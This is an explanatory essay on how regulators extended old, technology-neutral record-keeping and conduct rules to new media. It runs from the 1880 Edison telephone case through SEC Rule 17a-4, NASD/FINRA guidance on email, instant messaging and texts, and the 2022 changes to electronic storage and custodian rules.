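# How Old Record-Keeping and Conduct Rules Were Extended from Email to Chatbots

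## What a technology-neutral rule is and how regulators extend one

Regulators often apply an existing rule to a means of communication that did not exist when lawmakers wrote it. They have applied rules about letters, memoranda and telephone calls to email, instant messages, texting apps and, lately, chatbots, mostly without new legislation. This is easier when a rule is technology-neutral, meaning that it defines a duty by content, purpose or effect and names no particular device or medium. An extension applies an existing rule to a medium that lawmakers did not name in it. English judges made an early and unusually clear extension in 1880.

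### The telephone as a telegraph

In 1869 Parliament gave the Postmaster-General, the minister in charge of the Post Office, a monopoly on sending telegrams. It defined a telegram as a message sent by telegraph, and a telegraph as including "any apparatus for transmitting messages or other communications by means of electric signals". Every such apparatus at the time worked by breaking and restoring a current, which produced the clicks of Morse code. Then Alexander Graham Bell and Thomas Edison found ways to send a voice down a wire. When a company set up in London in 1879 to exploit the new patents, the Attorney General took it to court for breaching the monopoly.

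In *Attorney-General v Edison Telephone Company of London*, the company argued that an Act could not apply to a process unknown when Parliament passed it. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, supported the telephone's defenders. In *Legal Testimony*, dated January 20th, 1880, he conceded that he had given the Encyclopaedia Britannica an "exceedingly general" definition of the telegraph, but swore that he had never meant it to include Bell's or Edison's instrument.

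Mr Justice Stephen, who gave the judgment, accepted that Parliament had not foreseen the telephone but thought it had used "language embracing future discoveries as to the use of electricity". He also considered the purpose of the telegraph legislation. An Act of 1863 had let telegraph companies open streets, lay wires and put posts on roofs because they sent information by electricity along wires, and he thought it absurd that their powers and duties should depend on the kind of apparatus at the end of the wire. Regulators who extend rules today still rely, as he did, on both the breadth of the wording and its purpose.

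The ruling put telephone companies under the Post Office's licensing power. From 1880 the country therefore had a state monopoly on telephones, which Parliament had not voted for in 1869. It was unclear for years how much further the ruling went. In 1898 a member of Parliament asked whether any court had treated a telephone as a telegraph for purposes other than the monopoly. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the minister replied only that the court's words were "very wide". As late as 2002, the Court of Appeal applied the Edison case in deciding that a cloned human embryo fell within a statute whose definition of an embryo referred to fertilisation.

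### Legal instruments and kinds of rule

Stephen was interpreting a statute, a law passed by a legislature. Most of the extensions that matter for email and chatbots began instead with an agency. Legislatures often leave details to agencies such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, and the agencies write rules that bind people much as statutes do. To change a rule's text, an agency goes through rulemaking, in which it publishes a proposal, takes public comment and holds a final vote. Issuing guidance is quicker, because the agency officially states how it reads a rule without changing the text. In an enforcement action, the agency goes before a court or its own tribunal and accuses a particular firm or person of breaking a rule. Some industries also have a self-regulatory organization, an industry body with legal power to police its members.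 For US brokers, that body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), known until 2007 as NASD.

A record rule sets out what a firm must write down, keep and produce to a regulator. SEC Rule 17a-4, for example, requires brokers to preserve communications about their business. A conduct rule sets out how a firm must behave, for example by not misleading its customers. Regulators can extend conduct rules to a new medium fairly easily, since a false statement about a bond is as false in a chat window as in a letter. Record rules are harder to extend because firms must capture, store and retrieve the messages, and the engineering changes with every medium.

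They also differ in wording. *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (Ohm, 2010) gives an example of each style. The US Copyright Act covers copies in which a work is fixed "by any method now known or later developed". The Pen Register Act of 1986, which regulates the logging of numbers that a telephone dials, applied only to a device attached to a telephone line until 2001, when Congress substituted a phrase covering all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". Most statutes fall between these two styles, and some look more specific than they are. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, defines a computer by listing electronic, magnetic, optical and electrochemical devices. Congress meant the list to leave nothing out, and a federal appeals court has read it to include every cell phone and every iPod.

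### The argument over neutral wording

Policymakers have long treated neutrality as nearly self-evident. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, objected that its supporters were using the term in several different senses, and asked whether it really was "as desirable as motherhood and apple pie". Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, separates two hopes that people attach to it. One is fairness between technologies, meaning that the law should not favor one product over a rival that does the same job. The other is durability, meaning that the law should keep working as technology changes.

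Both hopes respond to real failures. Congress wrote the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 to compensate copyright owners for copying onto digital tape. Copying then moved to the internet, where the Act did nothing for them. US foreign-intelligence law failed on fairness. Ohm recounts that intelligence agencies trying to monitor a foreigner abroad faced serious procedural hurdles if the messages happened to travel by fiber-optic cable, and almost none if they went by satellite. The director of national intelligence complained that the law tied national security to "a snapshot of outdated technology". Congress temporarily removed the difference in 2007 and removed it again in 2008.

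The most common complaint about technology-neutral rules is that they are vague, and Bennett Moses illustrates how this vagueness arises. Suppose lawmakers want safer cars and require anti-lock brakes. That favors one product, so they instead require cars to stop within a set distance from a given speed on a road with a given amount of water. Any kind of brake that can do this qualifies. But a car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits would fail the test, even though it serves the purpose. The only wording that would hold up against every invention is something like "All must act so as to preserve human life", which is too vague to make any manufacturer redesign a car. She advises drafting at the most general level at which the rule still has some practical effect, and accepting that even this will sometimes fail.

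Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, describes the same tension as a trade-off between laws that last and laws that people can follow with confidence. He suggests layering abstract provisions above concrete ones and reviewing the mixture periodically. Vague rules burden some companies more than others. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, point out that a small company knows what to do when a standard names a component but may have to guess when it names only a result. Some regulations therefore add examples of technologies that comply. Regulators' guidance can serve a similar purpose, and for that reason *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recommends combining a broad, stable statute with guidelines that officials can amend faster.

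A second complaint is that neutral rules reach things nobody debated. Greenberg's *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016) makes this complaint about copyright, and Linford's *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing* (2016) explains and answers it. Greenberg argues that Congress cannot predict inventions, so it cannot know whether applying old law to them will serve the law's aims or defeat them. Congress then puts off revisiting a neutral statute because it believes the statute needs no updating. Meanwhile, established businesses are protected against newcomers, and judges still end up examining how the technology works. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found different grounds of liability, partly because the systems differed in design.

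Greenberg would have Congress list categories of technology and let an agency decide whether a new one is equivalent. Most inventions outside the list would pay a compulsory license, a fee that the agency sets and the copyright owner cannot refuse. Linford replies that this replaces one unclear boundary with many, and that copyright owners would have to wait for an agency to tell them whether they had a right at all. He adds that Congress deliberately chose to cover old and new technology alike. He seems right about the drafting. Neutral drafting still has a drawback, though, because a legislature that decides in advance to cover everything does not know what it has covered. Craig goes further in *Technological Neutrality*, arguing that carrying a right unchanged into a new setting is not neutral, since the balance of interests around it may have shifted.

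Ohm mainly worries about who decides on surveillance powers. When Congress ties a surveillance law to a device, the law lapses in practice once people stop using the device, and the executive has to ask Congress for new powers. Ohm calls this a technology sunset and thinks it is healthy. If the wording is technology-neutral, the executive never needs to ask. He also answers the usual arguments for neutrality by saying that consistency is a mistake where technologies differ, that a law with no gaps will cover too much, and that the slowness of Congress is a poor reason to exclude it from decisions about surveillance.

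This argument is persuasive for surveillance, where the state gains from a law's broad coverage and has every incentive to return to the legislature when the law no longer covers what it needs. It applies poorly to a broker's duty to keep records. If that duty had ended when brokers stopped using typewriters, brokers would have benefited and would have been unlikely to petition Congress to restore it. Even within surveillance law, neutrality does not always favor the state. In *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence*, Cooper (2026) wants the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which governs official access to electronic messages, to be more technology-neutral, partly because it gives those messages weaker protection against wiretapping than it gives speech. The Act's drafters meant it to accommodate new technology, but parts of it are now decades out of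 date, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026).

AI has revived the debate over technology-neutral rules. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) defends old general law against the hundreds of bills aimed at new technologies. He argues that technology-specific laws entrench incumbents and soon go out of date, while the ordinary law of fraud, contract and injury can be applied to chatbots as it was to elevators. But he wants judges to adapt that law case by case. He argues that agencies increasingly avoid rulemaking because it is slow and open to legal attack, and rely instead on guidance and informal enforcement that the public can barely see or contest. He therefore objects to the method regulators most often use to apply old law to new technology.

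Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, are much less hostile to new rules than Dickinson, but they also prefer rules that do not depend on a system's technical make-up. The same model can write children's stories, draft legal documents or help screen job applicants, and these uses share little beyond technical properties such as the model's size and the computing power behind it. Such properties are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm, so Wang and colleagues recommend regulating uses and effects.

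### How an extension proceeds

To extend a rule, somebody, usually agency staff, first asks whether its existing words already cover the new medium. Bennett Moses's classification of the legal problems that technology causes suggests roughly how far this approach can go. Interpretation can settle whether a new thing belongs in an old category, as Stephen did for the telephone. Attention to purpose can also correct some rules that cover too much or too little. Interpretation cannot supply a rule where none exists, and it helps little when a rule's original justification has gone.

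Technical requirements can contain outdated assumptions. American courts used to admit a business record without its author's testimony only if, among other conditions, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. A computer that constantly updates its files keeps no such original, and the paper brought to court was a print-out made for the trial. Many courts altered the rule to admit these print-outs. The drafters of the federal rules on pre-trial disclosure instead changed the text, adding computer data in 1970 to a list that had named papers, books, letters and photographs.

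An agency then has to enforce its reading by bringing cases against firms that carried on as before. Firms resist in court or by lobbying, often well before any penalty. For example, Thomson swore his affidavit months before the judges heard the Edison case. Firms still make much the same argument, that lawmakers never had the new medium in mind.

Eventually either a court rules on the reading or somebody amends the text. In 2007, Bennett Moses expected American agencies to settle most doubts about the statutes they administer, because under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* doctrine judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, so an agency that extends a statute must now persuade a judge that its reading is the best one. Judges still defer somewhat to an agency's reading of its own rules.

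Even under *Chevron*, an extension could fail. In 1995 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against discrimination at work, announced that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected healthy people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The Supreme Court later undercut that view in cases about other conditions. It reasoned that because the Act used the present tense "limits", it did not cover disabilities a person might develop in the future. In 2008 Congress protected people with genetic risks through a separate statute on genetic information.

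## How a 1930s record-keeping rule came to cover email, instant messages and texts

SEC Rule 17a-4(b)(4) covers a broker's email, instant messages and texts without naming them. It requires a brokerage firm to keep "originals of all communications received and copies of all communications sent", "including inter-office memoranda and communications", when they relate to "its business as such". The firm must keep them for at least three years, and for the first two in an easily accessible place. The current text is in *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The only kinds of communication it names are memoranda, sales scripts and some recorded telephone calls.

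### The wording and its date

The SEC almost certainly adopted the rule in 1939. Its *Commission Guidance to Broker-Dealers on the Use of Electronic Storage Media* (2001) cites the adopting release, No. 2304 of November 13, 1939. *AI Prompts and Responses*, a 2026 article by Diamond and Sheridan for brokers' lawyers and compliance staff, dates the rule to 1935. Brokers began keeping the records in January 1940, according to the SEC Historical Society's *1940 timeline*, and by the middle of that year the SEC's regional offices had carried out 560 inspections. The offices attributed most of the early violations to negligence.

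The wording has barely changed since at least 1948, when the Federal Register (1948), the government's official journal, printed the paragraph with the phrase "relating to his business as such". The SEC has since replaced "his" with "its" but has never added email. It has added a firm's internal approvals of messages, any message covered by a self-regulatory organization's rules on public communications, and sales scripts and recordings for security-based swaps, a class of derivative.

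The rule does not define "communications". The words "originals" and "copies" imply something a firm can file, which would exclude an unrecorded telephone call. The SEC explicitly added recorded calls, but only the recordings that the law on security-based swaps already required firms to keep. Typed messages fit the original wording without such an addition. The rule refers to messages that the firm sends, but a firm can write only through its staff, and the NASD has interpreted the rule to cover messages from "the firm or its employees".

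Because the rule mentions inter-office memoranda, the duty was never limited to letters to customers. An email between two traders about a deal is therefore a record, as a paper memo between them would have been in 1948.

The phrase "business as such" is awkward, but neighboring paragraphs in the 1948 text help explain it. They refer to bills and financial statements relating to the business "of such member, broker or dealer, as such", so the natural meaning is business that the firm does as a broker. If a brokerage rents out a spare floor, its letters to the tenant about the heating would probably not count. The SEC has never drawn the boundary clearly, as Diamond and Sheridan point out, and firms have complained about that for years. Diamond and Sheridan also report that in February 2026 a brokerage, Arete Wealth Management, failed to persuade a federal court that the phrase was unconstitutionally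 vague and that some of its staff's texts had nothing to do with its securities business.

### The SEC's two releases on email

By the mid-1990s, brokers wanted to know whether email could replace paper. The SEC dealt first with the documents that brokers must deliver to customers. In *Use of Electronic Media by Broker-Dealers, Transfer Agents, and Investment Advisers* (May 9, 1996), the SEC accepted electronic delivery and reminded firms that the rules on fraud and record-keeping still applied.

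The NASD at that time required firms to review all of their representatives' letters to the public about buying or selling securities. If emails counted as letters, supervisors would have to read every email of this kind. In a footnote about supervision, the SEC urged the self-regulatory organizations to adapt their rules, and said that supervision should depend on "the content and audience of the message" and not merely on its electronic form. Regulators quoted that sentence for years afterwards. The SEC suggested, for example, that an email that replaced a telephone call would often need no approval before it was sent.

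So the test began as a way of sparing brokers some work. The Investment Company Institute (1996), which represents mutual funds, wrote that July that it strongly supported the SEC's view. In the same footnote, the SEC acknowledged that firms were worried about the cost of storing electronic messages for years and promised to discuss it with them.

The SEC turned to record-keeping nine months later, in a release issued on February 5, 1997 (the NASD later dated it to January). Most of the release changed the rules on how firms could store records, after a full rulemaking with a proposal in 1993 and 13 comment letters. Two paragraphs at the end interpreted how Rule 17a-4(b)(4) applied to email, without changing the rule's wording. SEC (1997) observed that brokers used email for important business with colleagues, customers and the public, and also for matters unrelated to the business. It concluded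 that "the content of the electronic communication is determinative", so firms had to keep only the messages relating to their business as such.

The rule covers all communications, and its only condition concerns their subject matter, so it applies to email. This reading also fits the rule's purpose, because the SEC describes these records as its primary means of checking whether brokers obey the securities laws, and an inspector who could read a firm's memoranda but not its email would miss more each year.

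The SEC dropped "audience" from the second release without explaining why, but the rule's wording suggests a reason. The record rule covers internal memoranda and customer letters alike, so whether a firm must keep a copy does not depend on who receives the message. Supervision does have to take account of the recipient, because a misleading circular to a thousand customers does more damage than a misleading letter to one.

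### Banning what a firm cannot monitor

The self-regulatory organizations then rewrote their supervision rules, and the SEC approved the changes on December 31, 1997. The NASD explained its version in Notice to Members 98-11 (1998). Firms no longer had to review every letter. They could write procedures to suit their size and business, check samples, and review email electronically, as long as a supervisor looked at some of each representative's messages to the public. A firm that did not read messages before they went out had to train its staff and test whether they followed the procedures.

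The notice also required firms to forbid staff to write to the public electronically unless the firm could supervise and review what they wrote. For example, the NASD expected firms to ban employees from writing to customers from a home computer or through an outside email service unless the firms could monitor the messages.

This changed what firms had to do in practice. The SEC had told them to judge each message by its content, but a firm can only judge messages it can see, so it has to decide in advance which channels employees may use. Two decades later, brokers got into trouble over this requirement because their staff used WhatsApp, which the firms had banned and could not see.

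Commenters, including a trade group called the Electronic Messaging Association, raised objections about the review of incoming mail and about how far a firm had to control the systems its representatives used (Federal Register, April 21, 1998). The NASD went ahead with most of the notice.

### Sorting new media into old categories

Record-keeping needed only one decision about a message, whether it concerned the business. The rules on dealing with the public were more complicated, because they already divided communications into categories with different duties. The NASD published an *Internet Guide for Registered Representatives* that put each new medium into an existing category:

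| New medium | Existing category | What the firm or broker had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public website | Advertisement | Get a senior supervisor's approval before use |
| Group email | Sales literature | Get a senior supervisor's approval before use |
| Email to one customer | Correspondence | Review it under the firm's own procedures, which could rely on samples |
| Chat-room discussion | Public appearance | Follow the content standards that applied to seminars and broadcast interviews |

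The analogies depend on how many people receive a message and whether the speaker can prepare it. A website is visible to anyone and stays posted, like a newspaper advertisement. A broker in a chat room answers strangers in real time, which is closer to a radio interview, and nobody can approve the conversation in advance. Email appears in the table twice because it can be a private letter or a mass mailing. A version of the NASD's rule printed in the Federal Register (1998) in May of that year defined correspondence as a written or electronic message for "a single current or prospective customer".

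Correspondence had meant a message to one recipient, so a broker who sent the same note to two existing clients had produced sales literature. The NASD could not fix this by analogy, so it amended the definition. From November 2003, correspondence included a message to any number of existing retail customers and to fewer than 25 prospective ones within 30 days. NASD's *Notice to Members 03-38* (2003) also defined a public appearance to include taking part in "an interactive electronic forum", which wrote into the rules an analogy that its staff had been applying to chat rooms for some time.

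### The argument that informal messages need lighter rules

The approach was harder to apply to instant messaging than to email. Instant messaging reached brokers as a consumer product included with home internet subscriptions, and early versions gave firms no way to monitor or archive messages. Many firms banned brokers from using it with the public. Others allowed it, reasoning that instant messages were less formal than email or paper and so did not have to meet the same requirements.

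The NASD rejected that argument in July 2003 in Notice to Members 03-33. It said that informality did not exempt instant messages from the general standards, and that firms should judge them by content and audience and supervise them as they did email. An instant message could be correspondence or sales literature, depending on the circumstances. The NASD also noted that many popular services could not save messages, which made them unsuitable for anything a firm had to keep. A firm that allowed instant messaging had to use a platform on which it could monitor, archive and retrieve messages.

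Informality did not exempt instant messages from Rule 17a-4(b)(4), which has no threshold of formality and already covered memoranda between colleagues. The argument for an exemption had some basis, since the SEC had said in 1996 that an email standing in for a telephone call might not need approval in advance, and an instant message is more like a call than an email is. But the SEC's remark concerned when a supervisor should look at a message, not whether a firm had to keep it. Informality is also a poor reason for exemption because people are often franker in casual messages, which makes those messages more useful to an investigator.

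NASD rules did not specifically require firms to review or approve internal messages, but firms still had to supervise their staff and keep any messages that concerned the business. To support this, the NASD cited a November 2002 settlement in which it and five large firms, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, agreed that Rule 17a-4 "is not limited to physical documents" and covers internal email. It added that firms had to keep relevant records even if their employees preferred instant messaging.

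### Social media, personal phones and texts

Each later notice applies this reasoning to a new medium. NASD's *Supervision of Electronic Communications* (2007), a joint proposal with the New York Stock Exchange, warned that a policy only five years old might not mention blogs or podcasts. It recommended that firms give employees a clear list of permitted channels and tell them that all others were forbidden. It also applied the 1998 prohibition to employees' own devices, which they could use to communicate with the public only if the firm could supervise, receive and retain the messages.

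In January 2010 FINRA, the NASD's successor, said in Regulatory Notice 10-06 that firms had to keep business communications made through social media sites (FINRA, 2010). A firm had to make sure it could retain those communications before allowing anyone to make them. FINRA repeated the SEC's 1997 position that a communication's content determines whether it must be kept, and did not address purely personal use of the same sites.

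FINRA's follow-up in August 2011, *Guidance on Social Networking Websites and Business Communications*, dealt with personal phones and other devices. FINRA again stressed that firms had to keep messages about their "business as such" in any form, according to Mondaq's *FINRA's Regulation of Its Members' Use of Social Media*, and answered questions about posts by outsiders and linked content. In April 2017, FINRA applied the same approach to text messages and chat apps in Regulatory Notice 17-18, again telling firms to make sure they could retain the messages before permitting the channel. FINRA's *Books and Records*, a summary of firms' duties, now lists emails, instant messages, texts, chat messages and interactive blogs as examples of communications that the rules cover.

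Each notice came after firms had begun using the medium, or at least asking about it, and from 1997 on none of the notices changed the wording that creates the duty. The cost of complying did change each time. Firms could keep email by archiving a server they already owned, but to keep texts they had to retrieve messages from phones they might not own, sent over networks they did not control.

### One text message, tested

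Suppose a broker on a delayed train gets a call from a customer with an order to sell some bonds. The broker then texts a colleague on the trading desk, "running late, and sell the bonds".

A broker's text to the desk saying "Sell the bonds" is an instruction to trade for a customer. That is brokerage business on any reading, so the firm must keep a copy for three years. Even if the firm keeps the text, Rule 17a-3(a)(6), in its 1948 wording, also requires a memorandum of each order and of any other instruction to buy or sell, including instructions between employees, with its terms and the time. If the broker had telephoned the desk instead, the memorandum would probably be the only record.

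"Running late" is harder to classify. If it means only that the broker will reach the office at ten, it concerns attendance, and the firm could reasonably say that this is not part of its business as a broker. If the broker is late for a meeting where the customer will sign papers for the sale, the same message does relate to that business. The content test therefore depends on facts that may not be in the message.

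Because the broker sent a single text, the doubt makes no difference. The duty applies to the whole communication, including the personal half, so the firm must keep all of it. If the broker had sent two texts, the firm could in principle discard the first. Few firms would try, because they would have to read every message and investigate the doubtful ones. *Broker Dealer Regulations Concerning E-Mail*, a practitioners' article, advises preserving every email of every employee in the investment banking or securities business, because the SEC has given so little guidance on what counts. The 1997 release allowed firms to keep only business messages, but in practice keeping everything that passes through an approved channel is cheaper and safer.

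The firm had to keep a copy of a broker's text whoever received it, but the supervision required depended on the recipient. If the text went to a colleague, no NASD rule specifically required a supervisor to read it. A text to a customer was correspondence, which the firm could review by sampling. If the broker sent "sell the bonds" as advice to a group that included 25 or more prospective retail customers, the text fell outside the 2003 definition of correspondence, and a supervisor should have approved it first.

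Now suppose that the broker asks the customer "sell the bonds?" and the customer replies with a thumbs-up emoji. The rule covers communications whether or not they contain words, and the customer has accepted a proposed trade, so the firm must keep the emoji. But a thumbs-up means nothing without the question it answers, and an archive that stored replies separately, or dropped reactions because they are not text, would lose the order. The nearest guidance is in the 2007 proposal, under which firms had to be able to review correspondence in every language in which they did business with the public, and were to include industry jargon in the word lists their software searches for. By the same logic, a firm whose customers approve trades with symbols should have software and reviewers that can interpret them.

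The record-keeping rule covers a broker's message with a rocket emoji beside a company's name, because the message clearly relates to the business. The conduct rules are harder to apply, because it matters whether the emoji is a joke or a promise that the share price will rise. The content test requires a supervisor to consider what the emoji means but gives no way to decide.

If a broker texts "sell the bonds" and the message deletes itself after a minute, it is still a business communication, and the firm must keep a copy for three years. In 2003, Notice 03-33 ruled out platforms whose messages nobody could save. The 2007 proposal accepted encryption only where the firm could still monitor the messages. A self-deleting text that said only that the broker was running late would break no record rule.

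Even under the content test, a broker can say "sell the bonds" over an ordinary telephone line and the firm need keep only the order memorandum. If the broker types the same words into an app that erases them, the firm has broken the rule. This is odd, because people may well use the two in the same way, for quick remarks that they do not expect anyone to read later. The difference is that a typed message exists, if briefly, as something the firm could have copied. The SEC's test treats all kinds of written message alike, but the word "originals" still carries the old distinction between writing and speech.

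## Storage and delivery rules that had to be rewritten

The content test determined which messages brokers had to keep, and it worked as well for texts as it had for email. Another paragraph of the same rule, 17a-4(f), sets the conditions for storing those messages electronically. The SEC wrote these conditions in the 1990s for the equipment of the time. It relaxed them by interpretation in 2003 and 2019, and in 2022 it had to amend the text.

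### Records that nobody could erase

The SEC had never regulated the form of a paper record. A firm had to keep the page, and from 1970 it could keep a microfilm copy instead. By 1993 brokers were producing many of their records on computers and wanted to store them on optical disks. SEC staff allowed this at once through a no-action letter, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a particular practice, and the SEC proposed a rule to match. The disks were "write once, read many", or WORM. A laser permanently burned a pattern into a metal film, and a machine could read it any number of times.

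Some commenters wanted to use optical tape or CD-ROMs, so the final rule of 1997 did not name a device. Instead, the SEC set standards that any storage medium could meet, above all that it preserve records "exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format". But firms had to put serial numbers on their storage units and give 90 days' notice before using anything other than optical disks. KMWorld's trade article *SEC rule changes* concluded that the rule still effectively limited brokers to optical storage. SEC (2022) acknowledged that the agency had intended a neutral rule but had been guided by the main storage method of the time.

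Brokers set out their complaints in the Securities Industry Association's *SEC Record Storage Rule* (2003), a letter from their trade group to senior SEC staff. One firm had estimated that copying a day's email from 3,200 accounts took 25 minutes to optical disk and one second to its ordinary storage. That delay seems tolerable for a job that can run overnight, but retrieval was a more serious problem. A cabinet of 250 disks held about 1.3 terabytes and could read only six disks at a time, while a large broker with 10,000 email users produced about three terabytes a year. Firms whose staff needed the records therefore kept a second copy on faster equipment.

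The association also pointed out that the SEC had always accepted the risk of tampering with paper, since anyone could retype a page and slip it into a file. It argued that the rule burdened only honest firms, because a firm that kept no records did not have to worry about their format. It also cited the E-SIGN Act of 2000, in which Congress let accurate and accessible electronic records satisfy legal duties to keep records and limited what agencies could add. The SEC had decided in 2001 that its rule was consistent with the Act, and it still holds that view. The comparison with paper is partly fair, but one person can delete thousands of emails in a moment, and brokers had recently been caught deleting them.

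In May 2003 the SEC relaxed the requirement without amending it. Its *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted magnetic disks, which users can normally overwrite, if built-in hardware and software controls that nobody could switch off prevented overwriting. One such system attaches an expiry date to each file and blocks every command to change or delete the file before that date. In 2019 the SEC accepted software controls alone.

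Passwords did not qualify, because they only make tampering less likely. Systems that compute a digital fingerprint from a record's contents did not qualify either, because a fingerprint can show that someone changed the record but can't recover the original.

The SEC could hardly have gone further under the rule's existing wording. A locked hard disk met the requirement because nobody can rewrite it until the lock expires. But brokers ran their businesses on databases that had to be updated constantly, because a customer's positions change with every trade. To comply, a firm copied records from its database into a locked archive, which held snapshots of the data at particular moments and had no other use.

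Regulators rarely used the archive either. Examiners generally took records from the working systems, which were easier to search, and asked for the archived version only if they suspected someone had altered a record.

Firms still had to keep electronic records in WORM (write once, read many) format. In December 2016 FINRA fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to do so, in most cases over long periods. Five Wells Fargo companies together paid $5.5 million. Two of them had failed to store about 350 million records properly between February 2015 and April 2016, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's 12 Fines of Christmas* (2016). FINRA said that increasingly aggressive hacking made the format more important. Its announcement did not allege that anyone had altered a record, although three of the firms had also failed to keep some records. The firms settled without admitting or denying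 the findings.

### A history of changes in place of a lock

In 2017 trade associations asked the SEC to replace the format requirement with a general duty to have appropriate systems and controls, as the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had just done. The SEC declined because it thought such a duty would add little to the existing duty to keep records and lacked a "specific and testable outcome". Instead, SEC (2021) proposed letting firms use a system with a complete audit trail as an alternative to WORM storage, and the agency adopted the change in October 2022. Firms may also use WORM storage for some records and an audit-trail system for the rest.

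The audit trail is a time-stamped history that the system must keep for as long as the firm has to keep the record. It must include:

- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it;
- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted it;
- the identity of the person who did so, if it was a person;
- any other information needed to show that the record is authentic and reliable, and to re-create the original.

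If a clerk corrected the price on an order to sell bonds from 98 to 97, the old rule required the firm to have a locked copy of the order showing 98. Under the new option, the clerk can make the correction in the working system if the system records the change, the time and the clerk's identity, and can still produce the original order.

The SEC narrowed its proposal after hearing from firms. A unique identifier can replace the clerk's name, and the trail can record that an automated process made the change. The SEC also dropped a requirement to re-create every interim version. For example, a broker must keep a daily list of its trades, but the audit trail covers only the finished list, even if the system updated the underlying data thousands of times that day. The SEC expected some firms to keep WORM storage for email, which makes sense because sent emails don't need editing.

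In the statement *Worms and Dinosaurs*, SEC commissioner Peirce (2021) called the separate archive "ossified" but asked whether the proposed requirements were technology-neutral either. The Financial Services Institute, a trade group, said they were not and would hold back future inventions. The SEC's draft had also defined an electronic system as one that "requires a computer to access the records". Commenters warned that even the word "computer" might become outdated, so the SEC changed the definition to a system whose records people can view and download.

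Peirce's question was reasonable, because the rule still assumes a system that can log its own changes. But the audit-trail option specifies a result that an examiner can check and lets the firm choose how to achieve it.

Guidance could not have achieved this because the 1997 text prohibited changing a record, while an audit-trail system allows changes and shows what the record used to contain. Staff could have issued another no-action letter, as they had in 1993, but firms would have had to rely on the staff's promise not to enforce a rule that still prohibited such changes.

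### A promise that cloud companies could not keep

Brokers often hire other companies to hold their records. In the 1970s the SEC found that it could not always get those records when a broker was in financial trouble, for instance because a storage company that had not been paid refused to hand them over. In 1977 it adopted Rule 17a-4(i), which requires the storage company to file a signed undertaking with the SEC. In it, the company promises to let the SEC examine the records and to promptly supply "true, correct, complete, and current hard copies" of any of them.

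This works for a warehouse full of boxes. But a cloud company rents out space on its servers, and its customers often encrypt their records and keep the keys, so the company cannot read or print them. In their comments on the 2021 proposal, several brokers' groups and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explained that the customer controls who can see the files. One group added that some providers refused to accept liability for making the promise, and that many brokers struggled to find a provider that would sign.

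The SEC considered cloud companies covered by the rule because they held brokers' records, and they could also cut off a broker's access to those records. A broker therefore needed a signed promise that its cloud company could not honor. In this case the rule's broad wording made matters worse, because it imposed a duty on cloud storage that made no sense there.

In 2022 the SEC added a second form of promise for providers that store brokers' electronic records. The provider acknowledges that the records belong to the broker, and promises to help the SEC reach them "within its ability" and not to obstruct it. In practice this means giving the SEC the technical support it would give the broker. If the broker fails, the provider owes the same help to the trustee who winds up the business.

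The second form is available only if the broker has independent access, meaning it can open the records, show them to an examiner and print them without the provider's involvement. A broker that must ask the provider to decrypt its files needs the original promise instead.

The SEC dealt with a related problem by interpreting its existing rule, without amending it. FINRA staff had found storage contracts that allowed the provider to delete a broker's records if the broker stopped paying. The SEC said that such terms were inconsistent with the rule, which already required brokers to keep their records.

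The 1997 rule also required an outsider with access to a broker's electronic records to promise to download them if the broker would not or could not. By 2021 brokers were objecting that this access exposed client data to theft. The SEC proposed letting a senior officer of the broker make the promise instead. Some companies that served as outsiders defended the old arrangement, and one praised the value of its regular meetings with clients. The SEC now accepts the promise from either an officer or an outsider.

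### Which clauses age badly

The storage rule and the custodian's promise each turned a feature of the old equipment into a requirement. The SEC wanted to know what a record had originally said, so the rule required that records on disk be impossible to erase. It also wanted examiners to be able to read records held elsewhere, so custodians had to promise hard copies, which were how people read such records at the time.

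A rule that names an obsolete device causes problems when it requires the device rather than just permitting it, because people must then keep imitating it. Until 2019, Rule 17a-11 provided for firms to send certain notices to the SEC by telegraph, according to the SEC's *Statement on Trading and Markets Proposal*. This did no harm, because firms had other ways to send them. But the rules on penny stocks, which are cheap and risky shares, required the customer's manual signature on certain forms. When the SEC allowed electronic storage in 1997, its staff therefore told brokers to keep those forms on paper.

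Regulators can issue guidance that a text message counts as a communication, but guidance cannot make a changeable record count as unchangeable, or a company's agreement not to interfere count as supplying hard copies.

### Sending documents to investors

Companies, funds and brokers must deliver many documents to investors, including prospectuses, annual reports and account statements. For delivery, the SEC relied on guidance for much longer. Its *Use of Electronic Media for Delivery Purposes* (1995) set out how companies and funds could deliver documents electronically, and in 1996 the SEC applied the same approach to brokers. That year it also made technical amendments to rules that assumed documents would be on paper.

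The National Law Review's *Paper Cut* (2026) explains that the guidance required notice, access and evidence of delivery. An investor had to know that a document was available and be able to open it, and the sender needed some reason to think it had arrived. The usual evidence was the investor's consent, so most required documents still go out on paper unless the investor has chosen electronic delivery.

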